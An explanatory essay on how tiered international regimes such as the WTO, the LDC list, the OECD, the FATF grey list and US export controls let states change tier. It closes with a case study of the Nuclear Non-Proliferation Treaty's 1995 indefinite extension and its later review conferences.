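# Graduation paths, sunset terms and reviewable placement in tiered international regimes

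## What is a tiered regime, and how can a state change tier?

A tiered regime is a set of international rules that sorts states into classes, or tiers, and gives each tier its own rights, duties or restrictions. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 has two tiers, one for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and one for all others. World trade rules give developing countries longer deadlines than rich ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy market economies, separates its members from countries that want to join. Governments also create tiers when they decide which countries may buy sensitive goods freely. In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that ranked countries by their access to advanced AI chips, the main source of compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems).

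Most of these regimes depend on some cooperation from the states in the less favoured tier. It is therefore useful for their designers to know whether such a state will accept its place more readily if it can earn promotion, if its placement is reviewed periodically, or if the hierarchy has an end date.

### Tiers that withhold and tiers that relieve

Some tiers withhold a benefit or add a burden. A country outside the OECD cannot vote in it, and a country under strict export controls waits for licences that its neighbours do not need. Other tiers lighten a duty or add a privilege, usually because their members are poor. Governments seek promotion out of the first kind of tier and resist promotion out of the second, because it would end their special treatment.

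States can be reluctant to leave a tier that gives them privileges, as Bangladesh shows. It was due to leave the United Nations list of least developed countries (LDCs), which receive trade preferences and other special support, on 24 November 2026. That June the country's finance ministry reported that the responsible UN committee had found Bangladesh well above the threshold on all three of the list's indicators, according to Xinhua's *Bangladesh granted 3 more years for LDC graduation*, but the government had still asked to stay on. In October the General Assembly moved the date to November 2029 and gave Nepal three more years too, as Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) recorded. Both countries can export to Europe free of duties and quotas while they remain on the list, and would lose that access on leaving. The Assembly cited economic uncertainty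 and external shocks, so the lost privileges may not be the whole explanation. But a country shut out of a chip market has no comparable reason to ask for a delay, so reluctance to leave a tier of this kind is poor evidence of how states would respond to a chance to move up a tier in export controls.

### Five arrangements, and a limiting case

A fixed list ties a state's tier to a fact that no later conduct can change. The clearest example is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA). The treaty's text sets the cutoff date, and any amendment needs a majority of the parties that includes every nuclear-weapon state. Each state in the upper tier can therefore veto a change to the tier's boundary. The parties may hold a conference every five years to review how the treaty operates, but no article provides for moving an individual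 state from one tier to the other.

A state graduates when it meets a stated test and moves to another tier. Graduation may bring more rights or, for developing countries, the loss of privileges. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses one of the most mechanical tests, which requires no judgment about whether a country deserves to move. It exempts a list of poorer members from its ban on export subsidies, and a country leaves the list when its income per head has reached $1,000, in constant 1990 dollars, for three years running. The WTO's *Annex VII(b) of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (2013) gives Egypt's income per head as $1,023, $1,041 and $1,066 for 2009 to 2011, so Egypt left the list. Indonesia had $944, $1,097 and $1,125 and stayed on, one year short. Guyana exceeded $1,000 in 2009 and 2010 but fell to $928 in 2011, so it also stayed on.

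The LDC list also uses a numerical test, but the final decision involves judgement. UN-OHRLLS's *LDC Graduation*, a guide from the UN office that supports these countries, describes the steps. A country must pass on two of three criteria (income, human assets and vulnerability) at two consecutive three-yearly reviews. Alternatively, it can qualify on income alone, at three times the normal threshold, if the income looks sustainable. An expert committee then considers other information, including the country's own views, before making a recommendation, and the General Assembly makes the final decision. The country keeps its benefits during a preparatory period that normally lasts three years, although Cambodia and Senegal received five.

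Accession is entry into a privileged group after negotiation and a decision by its members. Under the OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017), the governing Council decides whether to open talks, what the roadmap for them should contain, and whether to invite the candidate to join. Between the roadmap and the invitation, according to the OECD, specialist committees examine the candidate's laws and practices, ask for changes, and each send the Council a formal opinion. This is conditionality, which means making a benefit depend on reforms by the state that receives it. The criteria are public, but they include matters as broad as "like-mindedness", and meeting them gives a candidate no right to join. The Council can suspend talks at any point. Of the five countries that began talks in 2007, Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia became members, while the OECD put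 Russia's talks on hold in 2014. The European Union admits members on the same principle but requires candidates to adopt a far larger body of law.

Under reviewable placement, a deciding body re-examines a state's tier on a schedule or on request, and can move the state in either direction. The best-known case is the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes how countries join and leave the list. When a country's controls have serious gaps, FATF agrees an action plan with it and publishes its name. Once the country has dealt with all or nearly all of the plan, inspectors visit to check that reform is under way and likely to last. The next plenary meeting can then remove the country from the list.

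The United States can also move countries in either direction within its export controls, but the country concerned sees much less of the procedure. These controls exist partly to prevent diversion, the passing of controlled goods to a user or country that is not allowed to have them. The Commerce Department sorts countries into Country Groups, which help to determine which exports need a licence and how officials treat the applications. In May 2019 it moved Venezuela from Group B to the more restrictive Group D, partly because of what a notice in the Federal Register (2019) called Venezuela's "increasing dependence" on countries in other restricted groups. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security later described a review of all the groups, meant to keep them in line with American security and foreign policy. Placement therefore depends on American interests. A company can sometimes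 get better treatment than its country by becoming a validated end user, which the exporting government has approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

Time limits apply to a measure or a whole tier, regardless of any one state's merits. A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. WTO rules contain one for anti-dumping duties, the extra tariffs that a country may put on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Article 11.3 of the anti-dumping agreement, reproduced in WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, ends such a duty after five years unless the authorities conclude that dumping and injury would probably continue or recur. They must reach that conclusion through an inquiry called a sunset review, which has to begin before the duty expires. The ozone treaty used a simpler time limit.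 Under UNEP's *Article 5*, developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head of certain ozone-depleting chemicals could delay compliance by ten years, after which the controls applied to them as well. The article combines this time limit with a stated test for which countries got the delay.

At one extreme, states place themselves in a tier. The WTO has no definition of a developing country, and members announce their own status, although others can challenge a member's use of a particular provision. The status does not guarantee every benefit, since rich countries that offer voluntary tariff preferences choose the beneficiaries themselves. Still, METI, Japan's trade ministry, counts 155 provisions in WTO agreements that treat developing countries differently. Cui (2008), in *Who Are the Developing Countries in the WTO?*, distinguished five methods of identifying them (definition,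 listing, classification, self-designation, and selection by the country granting the benefit) and concluded that the trading system lacked a proper procedure. Other global regimes mostly rely on socio-economic criteria, according to The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*.

### Five questions to ask of any tier

To understand how a regime treats a state that wants to change tier, it helps to ask who decides, by what test, how often, whether the change can be reversed, and what happens if nobody decides. Labels such as "graduation" or "review" give little of this information.

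One body may assess a country and another decide its tier, as with the LDC list, where experts recommend and governments vote. Tests range from a published number to an open judgement, and even a numerical test requires design choices. For the LDC list's human assets index, the UN Committee for Development Policy (2023) set the threshold for joining at 60 and below and the threshold for leaving at 66 and above. A country that scores 63 keeps its current status. The gap stops small changes in the data from moving a country on and off the list, but it also means that two countries with the same score can be treated differently.

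Whether reversal protects or threatens a country depends on which kind of tier it is in. Under the WTO's *Implementation-related Issues and Concerns* (2001), a country that has outgrown the WTO subsidy list goes back on it if its income per head falls below $1,000 again, which insures the country against bad luck. A country that has just won access to restricted technology could lose it again, which gives the country a standing reason to keep complying but also a reason to doubt how much the promotion is worth.

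The default rule attracts the least attention, but it can settle the outcome because it determines what happens to a measure or placement if the deciding body makes no decision. When ministers adopted the $1,000 test in 2001, members still had to agree on how to calculate constant dollars. The ministers gave them until 1 January 2003 and provided that the committee chairman's method would apply if they failed to reach consensus. That method has applied since that day. Without the fallback, a single objector could have blocked the test indefinitely. In the OECD, by contrast, the Council must decide unanimously and has no deadline, so a candidate stays outside if the members cannot agree.

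| Regime and arrangement | Who decides? | By what test? | How often? | Can the move be reversed? | If nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty (fixed list) | The treaty text | A nuclear explosion before 1967 | Never for a single state | There is no move to reverse | Placement stands |
| WTO developing-country status (self-declaration) | The member itself | None | No schedule | At the member's choice | Status stands |
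| WTO subsidy list (graduation) | A formula; the Secretariat calculates | $1,000 income per head for three years | At each update of the figures | Yes, if income falls back | Country stays on the list until it passes |
| LDC list (graduation) | UN General Assembly, on expert advice | Two of three criteria, at two reviews running | Every three years | In principle, under a separate entry test | Country stays on; once the Assembly has set an exit date, it leaves |
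| Ozone treaty (test plus time limit) | The treaty text; the parties can revise schedules | Developing country with low consumption per head | Group review by 1995 | Only if the parties change the schedule | Full duties begin on the set date |
| OECD (accession) | Council, unanimously | Broad criteria, then committee reviews | No deadline | Council can suspend talks | Candidate stays outside |
| European Union (accession) | Member states, unanimously | Political, economic and legal criteria | No deadline | Members can freeze talks | Candidate stays outside |
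| FATF grey list (reviewable placement) | FATF plenary | Action plan all or nearly all complete, plus a visit | Three plenaries a year | Yes, FATF can list a country again | Country stays on the list |
| US Country Groups (reviewable placement) | US government | US security and foreign policy interests | When the government chooses | Yes, in both directions | Placement stands |
| Anti-dumping duties (sunset clause) | Importing country's authorities | Whether dumping and injury would probably continue or recur | Every five years | A new investigation can lead to a new duty | Duty ends, but may stay during a review |

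In most rows, a state stays in its tier if no one acts. The exceptions are the ozone treaty and the anti-dumping rules, under which whoever wants the special treatment or the restriction to continue must act.

### Acceptance and its signs

Acceptance here means a state's willingness to join a regime, comply with it and stay in it. Legitimacy is stronger, because it requires a belief that the regime has a right to rank states as it does. A government can accept a hierarchy it considers unjust if refusing would be too damaging. The grey list shows the difference, since the FATF itself describes public listing as a way to pressure countries that want to keep their position in the world economy.

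States' conduct is easier to observe than their beliefs. States join or decline to join, and they comply in full or only on paper. They protest, as developing countries did when the United States proposed uniform thresholds for graduation from developing-country status at the WTO in 2019. METI reports that these countries "strongly opposed" the proposal. States also leave, which the nuclear treaty permits on three months' notice if a state declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Finally, they build alternatives, such as a rival club or a domestic supply of the goods that others withhold, and can do so for years while formally remaining members in good standing.

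## Why might a way out make a lower tier easier to accept?

A state that might move to a better tier has something to lose by leaving or cheating, unlike a state placed permanently in a low one. This argument concerns only interests, but others concern standing. People accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they consider the procedure fair, and members of a low-ranking group behave differently when some of them can leave it. Researchers developed most of these ideas by studying people, so it is an open question how much of the evidence applies to governments.

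### What a chance of promotion is worth

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the argument from interests. In each period a state gets a benefit L in the lower tier, H in the upper tier and O outside the regime. While it is in the lower tier, its efforts to qualify for promotion, such as policing its exporters, reduce its benefit by c per period. In each period it has a chance p of promotion, which is permanent. It values a benefit one period away at a fraction d of the same benefit today, so a patient government has a d close to 1.

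Staying one more period costs the state O − L + c compared with leaving now. In return it gets a chance p of receiving H instead of O in every later period, and that prize is worth d(H − O)/(1 − d) today. The state therefore stays if

p ≥ (O − L + c)(1 − d) / (d(H − O)).

With L = 4, H = 10, O = 5 and c = 1, a patient state (d = 0.9) stays if its chance of promotion is at least 4.4% per period. At that minimum, the average wait is more than 22 periods. An impatient state (d = 0.7) needs at least a 17% chance, which corresponds to an average wait of just under six periods.

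| Illustration | Chance needed at d = 0.9 | Chance needed at d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4.4% | 17% |
| Better terms in the lower tier (L = 5) | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| Higher cost of qualifying (c = 3) | 8.9% | 34% |
| Better life outside the regime (O = 7) | 15% | 57% |
| 10% risk per period of losing the promotion | 8.4% | 21% |

The prospect of a distant promotion does little to keep a state in the regime when its government faces an election next year or a financial crisis now. Better terms in the lower tier are a more reliable incentive because they take effect immediately. If L − c is at least as high as O, the state stays even with no prospect of promotion, so a regime that states would lose a great deal by leaving doesn't need to offer one. If a state develops its own supply of the restricted goods, O rises, and the same prospect of promotion is less likely to keep it in.

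With an end date, a state is certain to leave the lower tier instead of only having a chance to. If the tier ends for everyone on a known date and no state has to do anything to qualify, then with the starting values of L, H and O, the patient state would wait up to 17 periods for that date and the impatient one up to five.

All of this depends on how likely the state thinks promotion is, which may be less likely than the regime announces. Suppose a regime announces a 20% chance per period, but a government thinks the promise is as likely to be a sham as real. It then puts its chance of promotion at 10%. The impatient state, which needs 17%, refuses, although it would have stayed if it had trusted the promise. The patient state stays at first, but each period without promotion makes a sham seem more likely. After six such periods, its estimate falls below the 4.4% it needs and it leaves,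 even though the rules haven't changed.

### Hope that runs out

The economist Albert Hirschman compared a similar reversal in developing countries to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973, *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*). When the right lane starts to move, drivers in the left lane cheer up because they expect their turn to come soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, they suspect foul play, and some eventually cross the line into it. Hirschman called the drivers' early good mood the tunnel effect. He thought tolerance of inequality was "like a credit that falls due at a certain date", and that rulers might get no warning of the date.

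In an example from Michael Rothschild's mathematical appendix to the article, one group's income grows steadily while another's stands still. The group left behind bases its hopes partly on the other's success, but gives that success less weight as time passes. If its members feel no envy, their satisfaction rises, peaks and then sinks back to where it began. The peak comes after five years if the weight fades at 20% a year. With any envy, satisfaction eventually falls below its starting point and keeps falling.

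Hirschman's evidence was observational. In a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, nearly half of respondents said their situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Yet most said industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, and they explained this almost entirely by the jobs others had found. These answers fit the tunnel effect but do not rule out other reasons for optimism.

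The effect also depends on conditions that international regimes may not meet. Hirschman expected it to be weak where people see the advancing group as alien, and where a central authority decides who advances, because those left behind then suspect favouritism. Promotion between tiers is nearly always a central decision. If a club promotes a close ally of its leading member, other states may learn only that alliances help. A published test would at least let them attribute the promotion to merit, though Hirschman thought the reaction to merit was hard to predict, since people might defer to those who advance, envy them or try harder themselves.

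The prospect of rising may also increase support for the hierarchy itself. In *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok (1998) asked whether poor voters might oppose heavy redistribution because they expect that they or their children will become richer. This hope can be realistic for a surprising number of people if income gains are largest at the bottom and shrink further up. For example, if three households' incomes change from 16, 64 and 121 to 40, 80 and 110, the middle household starts below the average of 67 and ends above the new average of about 77. It would therefore lose from a policy that levelled future incomes. In Bénabou and Ok's example fitted to the United States, three-quarters of families had incomes below the average, but two-thirds expected future incomes above it.

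The empirical evidence is mixed on whether the hope of rising makes people oppose redistribution. Bénabou and Ok's working paper reported the effect as a significant feature of American data. In the published version (2001), they concluded that the demand for social insurance probably outweighed it, because people who hope to rise also fear falling. Checchi and Filippin (2003) found support for the hypothesis in a laboratory experiment, and noted that the theory requires redistribution policies to last a long time and people not to be too averse to risk. Applied to tiers, the argument implies that a state close to promotion has little reason to join a campaign against the hierarchy. A state that also fears demotion would want the lower tier made more bearable.

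### Fair procedure

Psychologists who study authority argue that people read their treatment as a sign of how much the group respects them. As Osborne, Huo and Smith (2014) summarise this work, perceptions of fair treatment, and the feelings of respect that follow, predict whether people accept an institution's policies. The argument implies that a hearing, reasons and a common test should help a state accept a lower tier even when it is refused promotion. In the model above, by contrast, a state cares only about what it gets, so a fair refusal helps only if it improves the state's chance of promotion later.

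Rohan Mukherjee, a scholar of international relations, applies a similar argument to states in *Ascending order* (2022). He argues that rising powers want recognition as equals, and that open membership and fair decision-making make them more cooperative. The book examines the United States and the maritime laws of war in the mid-nineteenth century, Japan and naval arms control between the world wars, and India and nuclear non-proliferation in the early Cold War. Each case follows one country in one area of security over time, which helps to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the country's character.

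This is some of the most direct evidence about states, but three would-be great powers may be a poor guide to a small state with no hope of a leading role. The theory also risks circular reasoning, because almost any behaviour will fit it unless a researcher establishes what a government considers fair before seeing how it behaves. In LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), for example, Mukherjee says that China cooperates in institutions that are fair and open from its own perspective, and lists the UN Security Council among them. The Council is closed to new permanent members, but China already has a permanent seat.

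Survey experiments avoid that problem by controlling what people learn about an institution. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, gave people in four countries information about how such organisations make decisions and what they achieve. Both kinds affected beliefs about legitimacy, but the effects varied by field. According to Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, every quality tested mattered for economic bodies, while none mattered for the UN climate convention. In security, only information about democratic procedure and democratic performance changed people's confidence. An access regime for a sensitive technology would probably resemble security more than economic policy, and in security the general case for procedural fairness is weaker.

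### Leaving the group, and the problem of tokens

Social identity theory, developed by the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner, holds that people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. It predicts that members of a low-status group tend to look after their own interests if they can move to a better group. They are more likely to act together if they cannot move up and consider the ranking both unjust and open to change.

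Stephen Wright, Donald Taylor and Fathali Moghaddam tested the effect of open and closed boundaries in a laboratory experiment published in 1990. They placed participants in a low-status group and let them take a test for entry to a more privileged one. They refused entry to every participant and varied only the rules of admission. They told some participants that the better group was open to anyone who did well enough, others that it had a quota of either 30% or 2% for people from their group, and the rest that it was closed to them altogether. Each participant then chose a response, ranging from accepting the decision to urging the others to protest.

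Participants who believed that the better group was open mostly accepted the result or tried again within the rules. Only those facing a completely closed group favoured collective protest. Under the quotas, even the 2% quota, people still preferred to act alone, but they were more willing to break the rules. Wright, in the *Blackwell Handbook of Social Psychology*, cites a number of studies in which admitting as few as 2% of qualified candidates had this effect. Wright argues that a few successes make people think about their own prospects, and leave them unsure whether the system is unjust and whether others would join a protest.

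Tokenism of this kind could suit the upper tier. A club that promoted one state in fifty could say that promotion was possible and face less organised opposition than if it promoted none, although the other forty-nine would be no better off. The promoted state might not help them either. In the experiments reported in *Success under tokenism*, the few people who were promoted recognised that the system was unjust to their old group, but they supported only those members who accepted their position or sought to advance individually within the rules.

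If states in a lower tier don't protest, that is only weak evidence that the tier is fair. As Wright notes, onlookers may mistake the inaction of poor people under a military dictatorship for consent. Members of a losing party in a two-party democracy, by contrast, accept the result and organise for the next election. Reviewable placement is closer to the democratic case if reviews actually change placements.

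The quota results also suggest that token openness may change the form of resistance more than the amount. For a state under export controls, the equivalent of individual rule-breaking would be tolerating smuggling or secretly building a substitute. Either could damage the regime more than a joint protest at a conference, and would be much harder to detect.

### From persons to states

In *Status Seekers*, Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko (2010) used social identity theory to explain how China and Russia tried to restore their standing as great powers after the Cold War. Their later book, *Quest for Status*, describes emulation, competition and creativity as routes to recognition, and its cases include Catherine the Great's attempts to westernise Russia. On this account, established powers can encourage emulation by keeping their group open to new members.

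The laboratory experiments do not match the situation of states exactly. In the laboratory, the person who moves up leaves the low-status group behind. If the nation is the group, promotion raises the whole group and leaves no one behind. The experiments fit better if each state is treated as an individual and the lower tier as its group. The results then suggest that a credible path to promotion will weaken blocs of lower-tier states as each pursues its own promotion. They provide much less evidence about whether the public in any of those states will feel content.

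Governments also differ from experimental subjects in ways that should make tokenism less effective. They deal with one another for decades and employ people to track how many states have been promoted and which ones. Lower-tier states often have standing groups where they can confer, so they are less uncertain about who else would object. However, a change of leader can suddenly make a state more focused on the short term.

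Public opinion also links persons to states, but governments do much to shape it. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* reports an experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed views of international bodies more than messages from the bodies themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. A finance minister who calls the country's ranking an insult could therefore turn the public against a regime even if its review procedure is impeccable.

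### When a ladder makes things worse

When a regime publishes its tiers, every state can see which countries rank above it. Governments can sometimes tolerate unequal treatment that is left unstated, but a formal test makes their failure explicit. Wright reports that when people compare their group with a better-off one, a sense of shared deprivation is associated with support for collective action. States can make the same kind of comparison from a tier list.

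Frequent promotion may not solve this. In a 1944 survey of American soldiers, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues found more frustration about promotion in the Air Corps, where it was common, than in the Military Police, where it was rare. The usual explanation is that rapid promotion raised everyone's expectations. Hirschman and Rothschild suspect instead that an earlier survey would have found the Air Corps in better spirits, before many of its members had risen as far as they would go. They had no earlier survey to confirm this. Under either explanation, promotions raised hopes that the Air Corps could not satisfy.

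Success can also lead to new demands. Hirschman, following Alexis de Tocqueville, observed that people who have risen in wealth often remain discontented because older elites still shut them out in other ways. A promoted state may likewise gain market access but no vote on the rules, and then ask for one. Mukherjee points out that a club loses prestige as it grows, which gives the upper tier a reason to resist new members. If it stops promoting states for that reason, those in the lower tier will have worked to pass a test that no longer earns them promotion.

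The damage is probably greatest when a state makes the changes needed to qualify and the decision then stalls for reasons unrelated to its conduct. This has happened to some candidates for European Union membership. A regime that never offered promotion would have spared them this grievance, but it might have given them a more lasting one, as the discontent of many states in the lower tier of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests.

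## What happened when the nuclear treaty made its tiers permanent?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has never given states in its lower tier a way to move up. For its first 25 years it had a limited term, but in 1995 its parties made it permanent. The same tiers have therefore existed both with and without a set date for members to reconsider them.

### Two classes and a bargain

Article IX.3 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* limits the upper tier to states that tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in 1964. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons.

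States in the lower tier promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting material from civilian uses to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

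The treaty defines the duties of non-nuclear states more precisely than those of nuclear states. A non-nuclear state must bring its inspection agreement into force within 18 months of starting to negotiate it. Article VI calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date" but sets no deadline and provides for no inspector or penalty.

Changing the cutoff would be close to impossible, because Article VIII requires the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sits on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. An approved amendment would still bind only the states that ratified it.

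The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 would have made the treaty permanent from the start. Italy and other states without nuclear weapons objected to binding themselves forever, and Article X.2 was the compromise. It called for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". This differed from an ordinary sunset clause because every option prolonged the treaty. The article did not specify what would happen if the conference failed to decide.

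### The choice in 1995

The treaty's wording left three options. The parties could extend it indefinitely, so that it would never come up for renewal again. They could extend it once for a fixed period, after which it would probably expire, since the treaty provides for no second extension conference. Or they could extend it for successive fixed periods, with a chance to intervene between them.

Russia, the Western nuclear powers and their allies wanted to make the treaty permanent. Many leading members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, opposed this but disagreed about the alternative. According to *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995), Nigeria preferred to extend the treaty for one short period, while Indonesia and Iran wanted rolling periods. Egypt would not endorse any option without progress towards Israel's accession.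 Supporters of rolling periods settled on a length of 25 years only in late April, after the conference in New York had begun.

By then they were far behind, because a majority meant 90 of the 178 parties and about 80 had already spoken in favour of permanence in the opening debate. Canada collected signatures for a one-sentence proposal and had 103 by 5 May, the deadline for proposals. The rival plan for rolling periods had 11 sponsors, and later 14. Mexico, acting alone, proposed permanence with disarmament recommendations attached. Rauf served in the Canadian delegation, so the article may overstate Canada's part, but the conference's official documents confirm the number of sponsors.

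The supporters of permanence could probably have won a vote. But the parties could not agree on whether the ballot should be open or secret, and many feared that a divided result would weaken the treaty. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, took up a South African proposal and negotiated a package with about 25 delegations. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1995) contains the result, which consists of three decisions and a resolution:

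- **A strengthened review.** Conferences would continue every five years. A preparatory committee would meet in each of the three years before a conference, normally for ten working days, and would discuss substance as well as procedure.
- **Principles and objectives.** The parties called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.
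- **Indefinite extension.** The treaty would continue in force without limit.
- **A resolution on the Middle East.** It called on every state in the region to join the treaty, and on all parties to help create a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab states required it as the minimum price of their acquiescence, and the United States refused to let it single out Israel.

The extension decision declared the treaty permanent "as a majority exists" for that outcome. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, explains that Dhanapala had found a way to get consensus that a majority existed. Opponents could therefore let the decision pass without endorsing it.

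Several delegates objected within minutes. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate said there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently. Nigeria's delegate argued that permanence without a timetable "removes the urge" to negotiate disarmament. Egypt's delegate could not support an indefinite duty for Middle Eastern states while Israel had no similar duty. All three still committed their countries to staying in the treaty and complying with it, even though they rejected the terms on which it had become permanent.

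### What the lower tier gave up

Until 1995 the non-nuclear states had some bargaining power because, as a group, they could refuse to make the treaty permanent. Rauf and Johnson report that the nuclear-weapon states, led by the United States, recognised that new language on disarmament would make permanence easier to secure, and negotiated accordingly.

The threat was weaker than it looked, though, because most non-nuclear states wanted the treaty to survive. It restricted them, but it also protected them from their neighbours' bombs. Rauf and Johnson think the powerful states underestimated how many governments already wanted to keep the treaty, and irritated some of them with needless lobbying.

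The bargaining power seems to have disappeared quickly. On 12 May, the day after adopting the package, the conference still had to agree on a declaration reviewing the treaty's operation. Some Western states, especially Britain and France, appeared satisfied with their victory and reluctant to compromise on disarmament. Leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement resented the pressure they had been under. Both groups rejected a text that would have reused disarmament language from the package, and the conference ended without a declaration.

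The non-nuclear states gave up their leverage in exchange for promises they could not enforce. Iran's delegate called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", but Rauf and Johnson point out that breaking the promises could not undo the treaty's permanence. The extension was legally binding, whereas the review process and the principles were political commitments. Those commitments did give the non-nuclear states a common standard for judging the nuclear powers and more frequent occasions to do so, on a schedule that Canada's delegate compared to visiting the dentist "four years out of every five".

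Rolling periods would have preserved a legal means of pressure, though perhaps a weak one. Under the 25-year proposal, each new term would have begun automatically unless a majority voted to stop it. The first such vote could have come in 2020, and stopping renewal would have meant ending a treaty that most parties valued. The approach of that date might still have produced another round of concessions, as the approach of the 1995 decision did.

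### What became of the promises

China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May 1995, three days after the conference closed. France announced in June that it would resume testing, and did so in September, as the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995) noted. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. There is still no treaty on fissile material and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East.

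The later review conferences have had mixed results:

| Conference | Agreed outcome? | Main commitment or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals |
| 2005 | No | Disputes over the agenda, the status of the promises made in 2000, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan and a conference on the Middle East zone, planned for 2012 but never held |
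| 2015 | No | The United States rejected a plan for the Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No | Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied at Zaporizhzhia |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme |

The treaty review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail, which had never happened before. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that successive drafts shrank from 13 pages to eight. The American delegation insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text up for a decision, so no state had to block it formally.

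The argument over Iran drew the most attention, but the five nuclear-weapon states also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first draft and the last. One item was the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, which had been central to the case for permanence. In 1995, Algeria's delegate noted the main nuclear powers' solemn assurance that a permanent treaty would not perpetuate their monopoly.

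The strengthened review fared little better. Early drafts in 2026 would have required the nuclear-weapon states to present reports on their conduct in interactive sessions during every review cycle. The draft issued for the final day required this only in the next cycle, and in a "private plenary", according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026).

### Protest without departure

In 2017, a large group of non-nuclear states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use them. It has no tiers, and a nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to eliminate its arsenal. The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories in late 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Its first review conference closed on 4 December with a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence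 (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026).

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty, nor have the American allies that rely on nuclear protection, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) pointed out. The ban therefore removes no warheads at present. It works mainly as a protest against the idea that five states may keep nuclear weapons for as long as they choose. But the protesting governments have stayed in the older treaty and continue to accept its inspections.

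Judged by what states have done, acceptance of the NPT remains high. It had 178 parties at the time of the 1995 conference and has 191 now. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. Four states outside the treaty's upper tier have nuclear weapons (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. The treaty is not the only reason, since alliances, export controls and the cost of a bomb programme also discouraged states from building nuclear weapons. Still, the record does not support a prediction that states will soon leave a permanent lower tier.

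### Was permanence to blame?

The main rival explanation for the discontent is slow disarmament, which predates the treaty's permanent extension in 1995. The review conferences of 1980 and 1990 failed to agree on declarations while the treaty still had a limited term. If permanence were the chief cause, relations should have worsened soon after 1995. Instead, the next conference produced the most ambitious disarmament commitments in the treaty's history.

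The limited term does not seem to have made the nuclear powers disarm either. Malaysia's delegate told the 1995 conference that the five powers had about 39,100 warheads in 1970 and about 41,200 in 1995. Today the world total, including the four states outside the upper tier, is a little over 12,000, so arsenals have fallen by about 70% since the treaty became permanent. The end of the Cold War explains much of that decline, which began before 1995. The decline therefore doesn't show that permanence helped, but it does count against the claim that an end date had been driving disarmament.

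The two successful conferences since 1995 also followed progress between Washington and Moscow. Russia's parliament approved the START II arms-reduction treaty days before the 2000 conference, and the two governments signed New START a few weeks before the 2010 conference. By contrast, New START expired without a successor three months before the 2026 conference opened. The pattern is imperfect, because the 2000 conference succeeded even though the US Senate had rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999.

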